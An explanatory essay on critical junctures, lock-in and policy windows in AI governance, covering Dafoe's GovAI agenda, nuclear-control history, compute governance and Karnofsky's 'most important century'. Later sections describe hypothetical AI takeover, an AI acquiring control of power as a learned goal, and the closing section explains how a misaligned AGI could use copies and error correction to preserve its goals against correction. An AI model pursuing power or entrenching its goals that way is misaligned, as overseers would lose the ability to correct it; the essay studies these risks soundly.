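# Critical junctures and narrow windows in writing on AI governance

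## What a critical juncture is and how it differs from a policy window

AI governance means using laws, company rules, technical standards and international agreements to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many writers on the subject believe that the years around the arrival of transformative AI will matter far more than the years that follow. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, though some writers use the term for AI that causes any radical change in welfare, wealth or power. The worry is that a few companies and governments will soon decide who controls the strongest systems, who owns the chips that run them and which international bodies oversee them, and that everyone else will live with those decisions for decades or longer.

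Political science has two ideas that fit this worry, and people often confuse them. A policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a policy because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome that then persists. Someone who shows that politicians care about AI this year has shown a policy window. That a critical juncture exists is a much stronger claim and needs more evidence.

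### A short period with a long legacy

The standard definition comes from Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), which describes a critical juncture as a "relatively short" period in which people's choices have a "substantially heightened" chance of affecting the outcome of interest. The period is short relative to the process it starts, so a decade can be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the following year. The chance is higher than before or after the juncture. In ordinary times, economic, organisational and ideological constraints leave even powerful people few options. These constraints loosen during a juncture and then tighten again.

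In a hypothetical case, governments spend five years negotiating an international AI agency that then lasts fifty years. Before the talks, a well-placed government has a 10% chance of affecting what sort of agency emerges. During the talks its chance rises to 40%, and afterwards it falls back to 10% or lower. This fits the definition because the government's influence temporarily quadruples and the agency lasts ten times as long as the talks.

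Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture is. Temporal leverage is the length of the legacy divided by the length of the juncture, which is ten in the invented case. The probability jump captures how far the probability of the outcome rose from its lowest point just before or during the juncture, and how close to certain the outcome was by the end. It concerns the outcome itself, not anybody's influence over it, so the rise from 10% to 40% above is not a probability jump. A rise from 10% to 60% over the five years in the chance of getting a strong agency (as opposed to a weak one, or none) would be one.

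They combine the two in a formula:

C = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the outcome's lowest probability before or during the juncture, P₁ is its probability afterwards, T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The strong agency scores about 0.33 × 2.30, or 0.76. Had its probability risen only from 90% to 95%, the score would be 0.11. The formula uses the logarithm of the time ratio so that remote events don't score highest merely because they are old. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to show what people already compare, usually without saying so, when they argue over which moment mattered most. They don't expect historians to calculate the scores.

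One of their examples is January 1933 in Germany. In the historian Henry Ashby Turner's account, a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but a military regime still was, and the decision lay with about a dozen men. That month settled the character of a regime that lasted twelve years, or 144 months, so its temporal leverage was 144.

The other example is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges, private litigants and the Court each had their own reasons to use the procedure, and every use made European law a little stronger.

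In 1963 and 1964 the same Court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. Europe's legal order could not have developed without these doctrines, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that the rulings were a critical juncture. The Court had a lasting motive to rule this way and a steady supply of cases, so if it had not done so in 1963, it might well have done so later. This test is demanding because even an indispensable decision fails it if the same people would have made that decision later anyway.

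A juncture is critical for a particular institution, and a period that remakes one institution may leave related ones unchanged. The claim that "AI is at a critical juncture" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what is at stake, whether that is chip export rules, the legal form of AI companies or a treaty. A period can also be critical without ending in change, if people seriously considered an alternative and narrowly rejected it. Researchers who leave out these near misses end up with a biased sample that includes only cases of dramatic change.

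### Why early choices persist

A juncture has a legacy only if something carries its effects forward. The mechanism usually proposed is path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Many scholars use the phrase to mean little more than "history matters". Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves it for processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because switching keeps getting harder. In the extreme case, called lock-in, an arrangement becomes very hard or impossible to reverse.

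Pierson illustrates the logic with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix, which could be anything from nearly all red to nearly all black. But the mix settles down as the draws continue, and the early draws affect it most. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth raises it by less than one percentage point.

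What plays the part of the extra ball in real life? Pierson takes four mechanisms from the economist W. Brian Arthur's work on technology, and they are easy to picture in a hypothetical agency that licenses AI models:

- **Set-up costs.** The government has already paid for the laboratories and the staff, and a rival scheme would have to pay again.
- **Learning.** Officials and companies get better at the existing procedure with practice.
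- **Coordination.** Once insurers, auditors and foreign regulators build their own rules around the licence, it becomes more useful to everybody who holds one.
- **Expectations.** Companies that think the scheme will survive invest in complying with it, which helps it survive.

Pierson also includes power, which Arthur's account of technology leaves out. People who gain authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, so that a small early advantage grows into a large one. Politics also lacks much of what corrects mistakes in markets. A bad public agency seldom loses its customers to a competitor. Politicians give less weight to the distant future. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term deficit, which he called "some other guy's problem". And those who design institutions often deliberately make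 them hard to change, to constrain rivals who later take office.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that avoidable bad paths are rare, because far-sighted investors have a reason to back an option that is worse now but better in the long run. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a good public institution or raise venture capital against the benefits it will bring. That seems right for treaties and regulators, but it is less convincing for the parts of AI governance that operate through markets, such as technical standards that companies choose for themselves, where an investor can profit from backing the better design.

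Persistence has other limits. Governments sometimes force everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with the metric system, although Pierson notes that switching costs were low there. People also organise against arrangements they dislike. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists counter-mobilisation alongside path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to shape AI's course. He faults two well-known scenarios of a gradual loss of human control because all their feedback loops make matters worse. Claims about critical junctures have the same fault if they consider only the forces that entrench an arrangement.

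Path dependence can start without a juncture. In the urn model, a small early accident is enough. But without some path-dependent process, it is hard to say what would make a juncture critical.

### Policy windows come back

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. Kingdon described three streams that flow more or less independently: problems that need attention, proposals that experts have prepared, and politics, which includes elections, changes of administration and the public mood. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as an often brief opportunity to join the three streams. Policy entrepreneurs, people who put time and money into a cause, try to join them before the window closes.

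A policy window resembles a critical juncture, but those who miss a window can wait for another. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) quotes Kingdon on this point: "If a chance is missed, another must be awaited." Many windows open on a schedule, with a budget, an election or the expiry of a law. Others follow an air crash or a freak election result.

Howlett looked for these patterns in Canada by counting how often six issues came up in the federal parliament between 1977 and 1992. All six followed fairly strong cycles. Acid rain had yearly and half-yearly cycles, and capital punishment had cycles of five and thirty months. Howlett counted mentions rather than laws, so the cycles show only that attention returned. Still, a critical juncture would be unlikely to recur every thirty months.

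A policy window can also close without any change in policy. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of American gun control. Public support for stricter laws can jump by as much as 20% after a mass shooting, but interest generally fades within a month, long before a bill could pass. After Hurricane Katrina, by contrast, Congress gave the federal emergency agency more authority to move supplies before a storm. Whether such a reform also marks a critical juncture depends on how hard later governments would find it to undo. Reformers who miss an ordinary window can wait for another, but after a critical juncture the alternative they wanted may no longer be available.

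### When a shock meets existing institutions

In *Why Nations Fail*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use "critical juncture" somewhat differently, to mean a large shock that magnifies small differences between institutions. Their main example is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50% of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Labour became scarce and wages rose. Lords in Eastern Europe had the power to hold wages down and used it, while lords in Western Europe lacked that power. As a result, serfdom grew stronger in the East and feudalism weakened in the West, which turned a modest difference between the regions into a vast one. Nagar and Eaves (2026) apply the case to AI in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*

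This version challenges the idea that choices made during the juncture matter most. If the eastern lords were already strong enough to cap wages, their response to the plague was almost settled in advance, and the decisive period was earlier, when they gained that strength. Capoccia and Kelemen make this complaint about older histories of whole countries, which often explain a divergence by conditions that existed before the juncture began. The practical advice also differs. If AI mainly magnifies existing differences, the useful work is to repair institutions before the shock arrives, whereas if it loosens constraints on the people in charge, more depends on who is making decisions at the time. AI could have the first effect on some institutions and the second on others.

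### The four parts of a juncture claim

Anyone who says that AI has brought some institution to a critical juncture is committed to four things:

1. The outcome is open now: more than one result is realistically possible.
2. Choices can move it: identifiable people could bring about one result instead of another.
3. The opening will close: the same choices will achieve much less later.
4. The result will last, for much longer than the juncture itself.

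Each can fail while the others hold. Turner had to check the first two against the documents, because powerful interests behind the scenes might have left those dozen men no real freedom to choose. He concluded that they were free. The second fails at a tipping point, where pressure builds for decades until it crosses a threshold. The change looks sudden, but no choice made in the final months is especially likely to alter it. The European Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 fail the third because the Court could have ruled later. The fourth needs a mechanism such as Pierson's and some reason to think that opponents will not overcome it.

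Historians can look back to see whether an opening closed and whether its result lasted, but writers on AI have to forecast both. They can still name the options that decision-makers are actually considering and work out what would plausibly follow from each, which is part of what Capoccia and Kelemen ask.

### Acting early against knowing enough

Even if all four parts hold, governments should not necessarily act at once, because they may not yet know what to do. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known and hardest to steer once they are clear. The political theorist Langdon Winner described the first half of this problem in 1980, writing that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technology, because choices later become fixed in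 equipment, investment and habit. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites this passage as a reason to study the US Senate's early hearings on AI oversight.

Waiting can make a government more likely to choose rightly but less likely to affect the outcome. In a made-up example, a government that acts now has a 50% chance of affecting the outcome and a 60% chance of choosing rightly. If it waits, the first chance falls to 20% and the second rises to 90%.

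If the result of a choice lasts, so do its mistakes, so whether to act now or wait depends on how much harm a mistake does. If only right choices count, acting now is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If a lasting mistake does as much harm as a right choice does good, acting now is worth 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10 and waiting is worth 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. With these figures, waiting is better once a mistake does more than two thirds as much harm as a right choice does good.

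Persistence is therefore a reason both to act now and to wait, because the longer a result will last, the more it matters to shape it and the worse it is to shape it badly. Governments could act early with rules that later governments can easily revise. If that halved the harm of a mistake and changed nothing else, acting now would again be the better choice, by 0.20 to 0.17. But it probably would change something else, because making bad rules easy to repeal usually makes good ones easy to repeal too.

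## Allan Dafoe's 2018 agenda and GovAI's case for early choices

Much of the later writing on AI governance builds on a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) when it was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI lab that sees a breakthrough coming. The lab concludes that with a big push it could probably reach superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in strategic areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering or AI research. It does not yet know which ability would come first, how to build the system safely or what rules would lead to a good outcome. Dafoe treats AI governance as the problem of preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

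Dafoe's scenario sounds like a critical juncture, though he never uses that phrase or mentions a window in the agenda. The scenario is not a forecast. He allows that the changes may come gradually over decades, and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that AI would surpass humans at all tasks within ten years, and about 25% within twenty.

Dafoe does see a "high leverage opportunity", but he attributes it to neglect. The benefits of governing AI well go largely to other countries and later generations, so few people had worked on it. The first people to work on a neglected problem can achieve a lot even if no juncture is near, but they lose that advantage as others join them. Ben Garfinkel, also of GovAI, later questioned how much leverage early work has.

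The agenda comes closer to a juncture claim in its discussion of institutions. Dafoe thinks that the right ones could greatly reduce the extreme risks of AI and perhaps eliminate them, and that without them the world may need "a technical miracle". He therefore clearly makes the first two of the four parts of a juncture claim, that the outcome is open and that choices can change it. He only partly supports the fourth, that the result will last. Extinction is permanent, and a totalitarian government with advanced surveillance and autonomous weapons might be very hard to remove, but he gives much less reason to expect that good institutions would last. The third part, that the opening will close, is mostly implicit, and the best evidence for it is a short passage about sharing wealth.

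### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Dafoe wants to build principles into institutions "today, when the stakes are relatively low", so that the principles are in place when they are needed. One example is a commitment to redistribute the wealth that AI creates. This commitment may be easier to get now because people care less about distant costs, extra money matters less to the very rich, and nobody knows yet who the very rich will be.

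In a hypothetical case, two countries each have an even chance of winning an AI fortune of 100 units, and each values a sum at its square root. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree beforehand to split the fortune, each is certain to get 50 units, which it values at √50, or about 7.1, so both should sign. Once one country has won, it values the full fortune at 10 and would lose by accepting a split worth 7.1.

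The chance of a deal disappears well before that, though. A country will refuse as soon as it puts its own chance of winning above about 71%, because 0.71 × 10 is 7.1. So information about who is ahead closes this opening, and it could arrive years before the technology does. If both countries are overconfident from the start, a deal was never possible.

Even a signed deal needs some way to hold the winner to it. Dafoe raises this problem and asks whether AI could help solve it, perhaps by adjudicating contracts, but leaves the question to other researchers.

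Dafoe has a more modest hope for security policy. Autonomous weapons and AI-driven influence campaigns look like milder versions of later dangers, so dealing with them now could "seed long-term beneficial precedents". A precedent makes a solution familiar and easy to copy, but it is a much weaker form of persistence than lock-in, since a government can ignore it if it sees a large enough advantage in doing so.

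### Four kinds of international body

For a dangerous race between countries, Dafoe considers four kinds of international body, each stronger than the one before:

1. A safety agency that sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
2. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also checks compliance and can authorise countries to impose sanctions.
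3. A body with enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. A body modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, a 1946 proposal for nuclear energy. It would develop the dangerous technology itself and hold a monopoly on it.

Dafoe calls the standards agency almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. The others ask great powers to give up progressively more.

Dafoe lists several conditions that make cooperation between governments more likely, and two of them are easiest to meet at different times. Governments need to believe that failing to cooperate would be very dangerous, and they are more likely to believe it once the technology is advanced. They also need to feel that they could survive a rival's cheating, which is easier while nobody expects a transformative system soon. If both conditions matter, the best time for a strong agreement is probably somewhere between now and the last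 minute. This timing problem resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but it involves fear of rivals as well as ignorance of the technology's effects.

### Preparing people for a decision nobody can plan

Two years later, in an essay also called *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) was more doubtful about early plans. He predicts that any attempt to solve the international control of AI many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much depends on details that nobody can know yet, such as which governments are involved and which parts of AI development they can control. He still considers planning useful, because planners learn things they can apply later. The aim is to have competent people in position, trusted by those in power, when the decision arrives.

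Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from the expertise researchers gain, the newcomers they train and the credibility they earn, rather than from the written product. This is a personal guess, and Dafoe was running a research centre, the kind of organisation that benefits if funders believe it. Dafoe also accepts that written answers matter more as a problem becomes urgent, up to the extreme case where somebody has to draft the constitution of a new institution.

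This fits awkwardly with the agenda's goal of embedding the right principles early. If nobody can write a good plan years in advance, choosing the right principles that early seems just as hard. The two ideas are compatible if early institutions stay general. For instance, a procedure for sharing information about accidents would be useful in many futures.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that there is one decisive period. Dafoe describes a superintelligence perspective, in which a system far more capable than any human may emerge quickly, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. But he takes just as seriously the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and no single person could have prevented these with a better decision at the right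 moment.

If AI is like that, both the risks and the opportunities to reduce them are spread over many scenarios. Openings might come at different times in competition law, arms control and labour policy. Reformers who missed one could work on the next, as they do with ordinary policy windows. Dafoe recommends a broad portfolio of work because either of the two perspectives could turn out to be right.

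Dafoe's later chapter *AI Governance*, which opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues), describes how lock-in could happen without any juncture, through what Dafoe calls value erosion. Whenever something of value gets in the way of winning a contest, competitors have a reason to sacrifice it. Countries and companies might give up privacy or equality a little at a time until nobody can restore them without falling behind.

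A common objection is that competition has gone along with rising prosperity and freedom for two centuries. Dafoe replies that this may have happened because industrial economies needed educated, free workers and governments needed their support. AI could reduce both needs, and people who lost that bargaining power would struggle to win it back. Because the process is slow, there would be more time to notice it and respond, but it might also never attract enough attention for anybody to act. It would also be very hard to say afterward which years had been critical.

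### Whether nuclear control was ever possible

Of all historical cases, Dafoe returns most often to the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) follows it in detail. In March 1946, a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's supply of nuclear raw materials and run every nuclear activity with a military use, and the United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

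The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN in June. It removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and required a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything important. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in effect ended it. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

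Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure of the Baruch Plan was "overdetermined". The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. If several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, a better negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too. In that case the outcome was not open, and the period fails the first test of a critical juncture, although it otherwise closely resembles one, with a handful of officials, about a year of talks and consequences that lasted for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe add that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the result.

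It was certainly a policy window. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense that ordinary politics had failed made officials take seriously a scheme they would normally have called naive. This counts against the advice to act while the stakes are low, because in 1945 radical proposals got a hearing because the stakes were very high.

People can also misjudge when a window closes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, puts the end of "the window" in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe's account points to 1946, so anyone who had treated the Soviet test as the deadline would have been about three years late.

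Some Americans thought that test was a long way off. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, encouraged officials to believe in a long monopoly. Dafoe's 2020 essay explains that Groves could do this because he controlled the information. Dafoe uses the episode to argue for having well-informed experts whom decision-makers already trust.

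AI would probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons. In the handbook chapter, Dafoe points out that AI has far more civilian value, that more people around the world can develop it and that dangerous uses are harder to verify. Even a successful settlement could be short-lived. The strategic value of further nuclear weapons levelled off, because a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from its 300th warhead. AI may have no such plateau, so an agreement that suits every great power this year might not suit them after the next advance.

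### Labs: from company habits to law

Later work by GovAI researchers and their collaborators deals with more specific choices. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes that labs building the most capable general-purpose models face safety standards, duties to report to regulators and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences.

Their reason for urgency is that models spread. A lab can restrict access to a model until somebody publishes, steals or reproduces it, and after that nobody can recall it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Even when companies kept models on their own servers, others commonly matched or beat their results within one to two years. Governments lose the chance to restrict a particular model once it spreads, but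 they get another chance with the next one. They run out of chances only if a model that has already spread is dangerous enough to do lasting harm.

Choices about labs could persist because company practices can become law. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that labs try out safety practices, which could become industry standards, then national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. European product-safety rules already rely on standards for their technical details, and members of the World Trade Organization have committed to use international standards where possible. A testing method that one lab adopted in a hurry could therefore one day bind companies in countries that had no say in it. By then auditors and regulators would have built their work around the method, and changing it would be expensive.

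Anderljung and colleagues see part of this danger, warning that premature regulation risks "ossification" and that rules can strengthen the companies already in the lead. They therefore want regular updates. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests beginning with broad principles and adding detailed rules as regulators learn more. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but leaves more to the judgement of regulators who may know less than the labs do. Anderljung and colleagues describe the regulatory problem in terms of proliferation and the pace of AI progress rather than windows or junctures. They imply that delay is harmful, but don't claim that a single period will settle how labs are run.

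### Chips: a hold that weakens with time

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists the global supply chain among the conditions that affect who will first deploy advanced AI. In 2024 Girish Sastry and colleagues explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why governments might start with that supply chain. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and governments can count chips and physically deny people access to them. Very few companies make the most advanced chips. Ideas and software lack these features because anyone with a copy can make another.

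Decisions about chips have lasting effects because the hardware stays in use. If a government requires a reporting feature in new chips, it cannot easily add the feature to the millions already in data centres, and if it lets a rival buy chips, it cannot take them back. But owners replace their chips after some years, so the effects of a bad decision about chips end much sooner than those of a bad treaty.

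The hold also weakens as training gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. If a training run costs $100 million and its cost halves every year, it will cost about $3 million after five years. A rule that applied only to runs costing $100 million or more would cover the original model but none of the later, cheaper models that match its ability.

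Cheaper chips alone would not lower the cost this much. Dafoe's 2018 agenda cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every three to five years. If it doubled every four years, the $100 million run would still cost about $42 million after five years. Most of the fall in cost in this example therefore has to come from better algorithms, which export controls on chips do not directly restrict.

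Pilz, Heim and Brown add that the biggest spenders also benefit from efficiency. These companies can use the savings to train still better models, so they will tend to discover new dangerous abilities first. Governments that watch them closely could get some warning, and then have a limited time to prepare defences before the same ability becomes cheap to develop.

Neither of these arguments depends on a critical juncture. Together, they imply that a window for action closes as costs fall, and that a new one opens each time the leading companies reach a new ability. But falling costs also limit how long the results of acting can last. Even if a government gains control over today's most capable models by controlling chips, many more people will be able to train equally capable ones a few years later.

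### International institutions: the first body gets the next job

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe four possible international bodies: a commission to build expert agreement about risks, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to develop AI and share access to it, and a joint project for safety research. The standards organisation resembles the weaker bodies in Dafoe's 2018 list. None of the four would hold a monopoly like the Atomic Development Authority's.

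Ho and colleagues mainly ask which functions the world needs and what kind of body could perform them. Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the Future* (2021) had dealt more directly with how early choices persist, treating new AI institutions as a source of path dependencies. Founders have to decide an institution's purpose, member countries, staff and equipment, and these decisions affect what it can do later. For example, a body without independent technical staff would find it hard to take on inspections, and members who benefit from a narrow mandate would have a reason to block a wider one.

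Dafoe's handbook chapter adds that governments tend to give a new problem to whichever competent body already handles something similar. Traffic safety agencies are the default choice to regulate self-driving cars, even though they need new ways to test software and guard against the hacking of whole fleets. The more a problem differs from what existing bodies handle, the harder it is to build a suitable one. So an agency that governments set up to write standards for chatbots could easily end up overseeing far more capable systems, with the membership and voting rules its founders chose for a smaller task.

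This is a good reason to take care over the first AI institutions, whenever governments create them. It does not show that governments can only create them now. Governments got a second chance after the Baruch Plan failed, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they created in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority proposed in 1946.

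## Karnofsky's most important century and the argument from lock-in

Dafoe wanted good institutions in place before advanced AI arrived, but gave little reason to expect them to last. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered a reason in 2021. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that what people do this century could determine what kind of civilisation fills the galaxy for billions of years. This is, in effect, an argument that this century is a critical juncture.

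### From automated science to a stable galaxy

The argument starts with a kind of AI that Karnofsky calls PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many, and it need not match people at everything else.

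PASTA could restart an old feedback loop. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources, so growth sped up. About two hundred years ago people stopped having more children as they got richer, and the loop broke. If resources could buy more AI researchers, the loop would resume.

In a simple model, the growth rate starts at 2% a year and rises in proportion to the size of the economy. After t years, output is 1 / (1 − 0.02t) times today's level. It doubles in 25 years, grows tenfold in 45 and becomes infinite in 50. A real economy would hit physical limits first, but it could change enormously before then.

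This explosion could soon produce digital people, computer simulations of human beings that can be copied or sped up like other software. Or the AI systems could take over. Developers train AI by trial and error and understand little of what goes on inside it. A system that earned rewards whenever it gained control of more electric power might end up pursuing it as a goal, whatever its designers had intended.

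In either case, those in charge might be able to stay in power. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a ruler who controls the software in which digital people live and could program it to return to an earlier state whenever somebody else was about to take power. Outsiders could still destroy the servers, but by then the servers might be light years away from them.

Karnofsky's 2021 roadmap to his *"Most important century" series* put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These forecasts now look cautious. By August 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), on one definition, at 77% by 2045, according to the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open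 problems in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the research at the leading labs. But nobody has automated the whole of science, and the productivity explosion hasn't happened, so most of the argument is still a forecast.

In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky gives odds for a weaker and a stronger claim, both assuming that something like PASTA arrives this century. The weaker claim is that this century is humanity's best chance to shape the change to a world that humans no longer run, which he thinks is at least 50% likely. The stronger claim is that enough becomes locked in to make this the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, which he thinks is at least 25% likely. Multiplying by his two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century gives at least 33% and 17%. His argument therefore requires only a significant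 chance of lock-in this century.

### Caution and competition

Someone who accepts all this may still not know what to do about it. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of thinking that lead to opposite advice.

In the caution frame, the worst outcome is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. The next worst is a scramble in which rival groups with very advanced technology copy themselves, spread through space as fast as they can, and perhaps fight. A negotiated settlement is better, and the best outcome is a long period of reflection before anyone takes an irreversible step. People who think this way want less money spent on AI research and more effort put into building trust between the major powers.

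In the competition frame, the most important thing is who develops transformative AI first, because that country or company will make the crucial decisions. People who think this way want to speed up the countries and labs they trust. They usually favour government funding for a big national AI project, while people who hold the caution frame usually oppose it. Both groups can agree that the period is a critical juncture and still disagree about what anyone should do in it.

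The disagreement depends largely on how hard it is to align AI. In a made-up example, a future with aligned AI is worth 1 if a trusted country leads and 0.5 if a distrusted one does, and a future with misaligned AI is worth 0. Without a race, the trusted country has a 50% chance of leading and the risk of misalignment is 10%, so the expected value is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. Racing raises the trusted country's chance to 70%, but it increases the expected value only if the risk of misalignment stays below about 21%. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from under 5% to over 95%. With estimates that far apart, racing could be better or worse than not racing in this example.

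Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition, because helping the good guys win is exciting and often lucrative, and because people are too sure who the good guys are. In a later overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he kept misaligned AI as his top priority and had "big reservations" about helping particular companies outcompete others. By August 2025 he was working at Anthropic, a leading AI lab, according to *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), Podcasts Distilled's summary of an interview he gave that month. The frames can overlap. He pointed out in 2021 that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it has enough of a lead to slow down later.

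In the overview, Karnofsky also questions Dafoe's advice to make commitments early, while the stakes are low. One proposal is to introduce a universal basic income before AI causes mass unemployment. Karnofsky doubts that this would be easier to pass now than once the unemployment has begun. He also fears that it is very hard to design policies today that will reliably help after such radical change.

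### Why no emperor has managed it

Karnofsky called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He expanded it in November 2021 in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he asked why rulers who wanted to keep things the same forever have always failed.

Societies change partly because rulers grow old and die, and power changes as it passes to their successors. New generations with different values also replace old ones. No government can watch everything its people do, and droughts or shortages can upset even careful plans. Advanced technology could remove all these sources of change. Digital people need not age, a full territory might have little turnover in its population, and whoever ran the servers could monitor everyone on them. Many governments today want improvement more than permanence, but Karnofsky expects improvement to slow eventually, which would make permanence more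 attractive.

He adds that a society that rejects lock-in can always change its mind, whereas a government that wants lock-in might need only a few years to make it permanent. If each generation had a 1% chance of choosing lock-in, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63% over a hundred generations and 99% over five hundred. This makes lock-in more likely in the long run, but it weakens the case that this century in particular is decisive, because if any generation can lock things in, the decisive choice may be thousands of years away.

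Competition between societies is harder to remove. A government with total control at home can still be attacked from outside, as the blog Overcoming Bias argued against Karnofsky. He answers that competition might end in several ways. The first country to build PASTA could gain the equivalent of centuries of technological progress over its rivals within months. The major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

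He therefore considers three kinds of long-run future:

- **Full discretionary lock-in.** Governments fix whatever features of society they choose.
- **Predictable competition.** Nobody is in control, but military rivalry favours the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, who end up filling most of the galaxy.
- **True dynamism.** The future stays open, perhaps because people have deliberately protected diversity and even randomness.

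Karnofsky argues that if this century determines whether we get lock-in or true dynamism, it could be the most important one even if the result is dynamism. That is less convincing, because an open future could still be locked in later. Keeping it open would require permanent protections, which would themselves be a kind of lock-in. He also thinks that most of his case survives without lock-in, because this could still be the last chance to shape the handover from humans to whatever comes next. But the fact that this chance will end gives much less reason to think that the results of today's choices will last.

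### A constitution with copies

The fullest account of how lock-in could work is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022). As MacAskill summarises the mechanism, a dominant power could:

1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it control of the police and the military, or build every police and military AI to obey the constitution.
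3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

Keeping several copies makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose each copy of a stored constitution has a 1% chance of corruption each year. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. With five copies and a yearly check that restores any damaged ones to match the majority, the constitution is lost only if at least three fail in the same year, which would take about 100,000 years on average. With fifteen copies, the chance of losing it within a billion years is about 0.06%.

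These figures depend on the assumption that the copies fail independently. That may be reasonable for hardware faults, but it isn't for sabotage, since someone who learns to alter one copy may be able to alter them all. So error correction protects a regime against accidents much better than against enemies. The scheme also requires developers to know how to give an AGI the goals they want. If they don't, a misaligned system could use the same methods to preserve its own goals.

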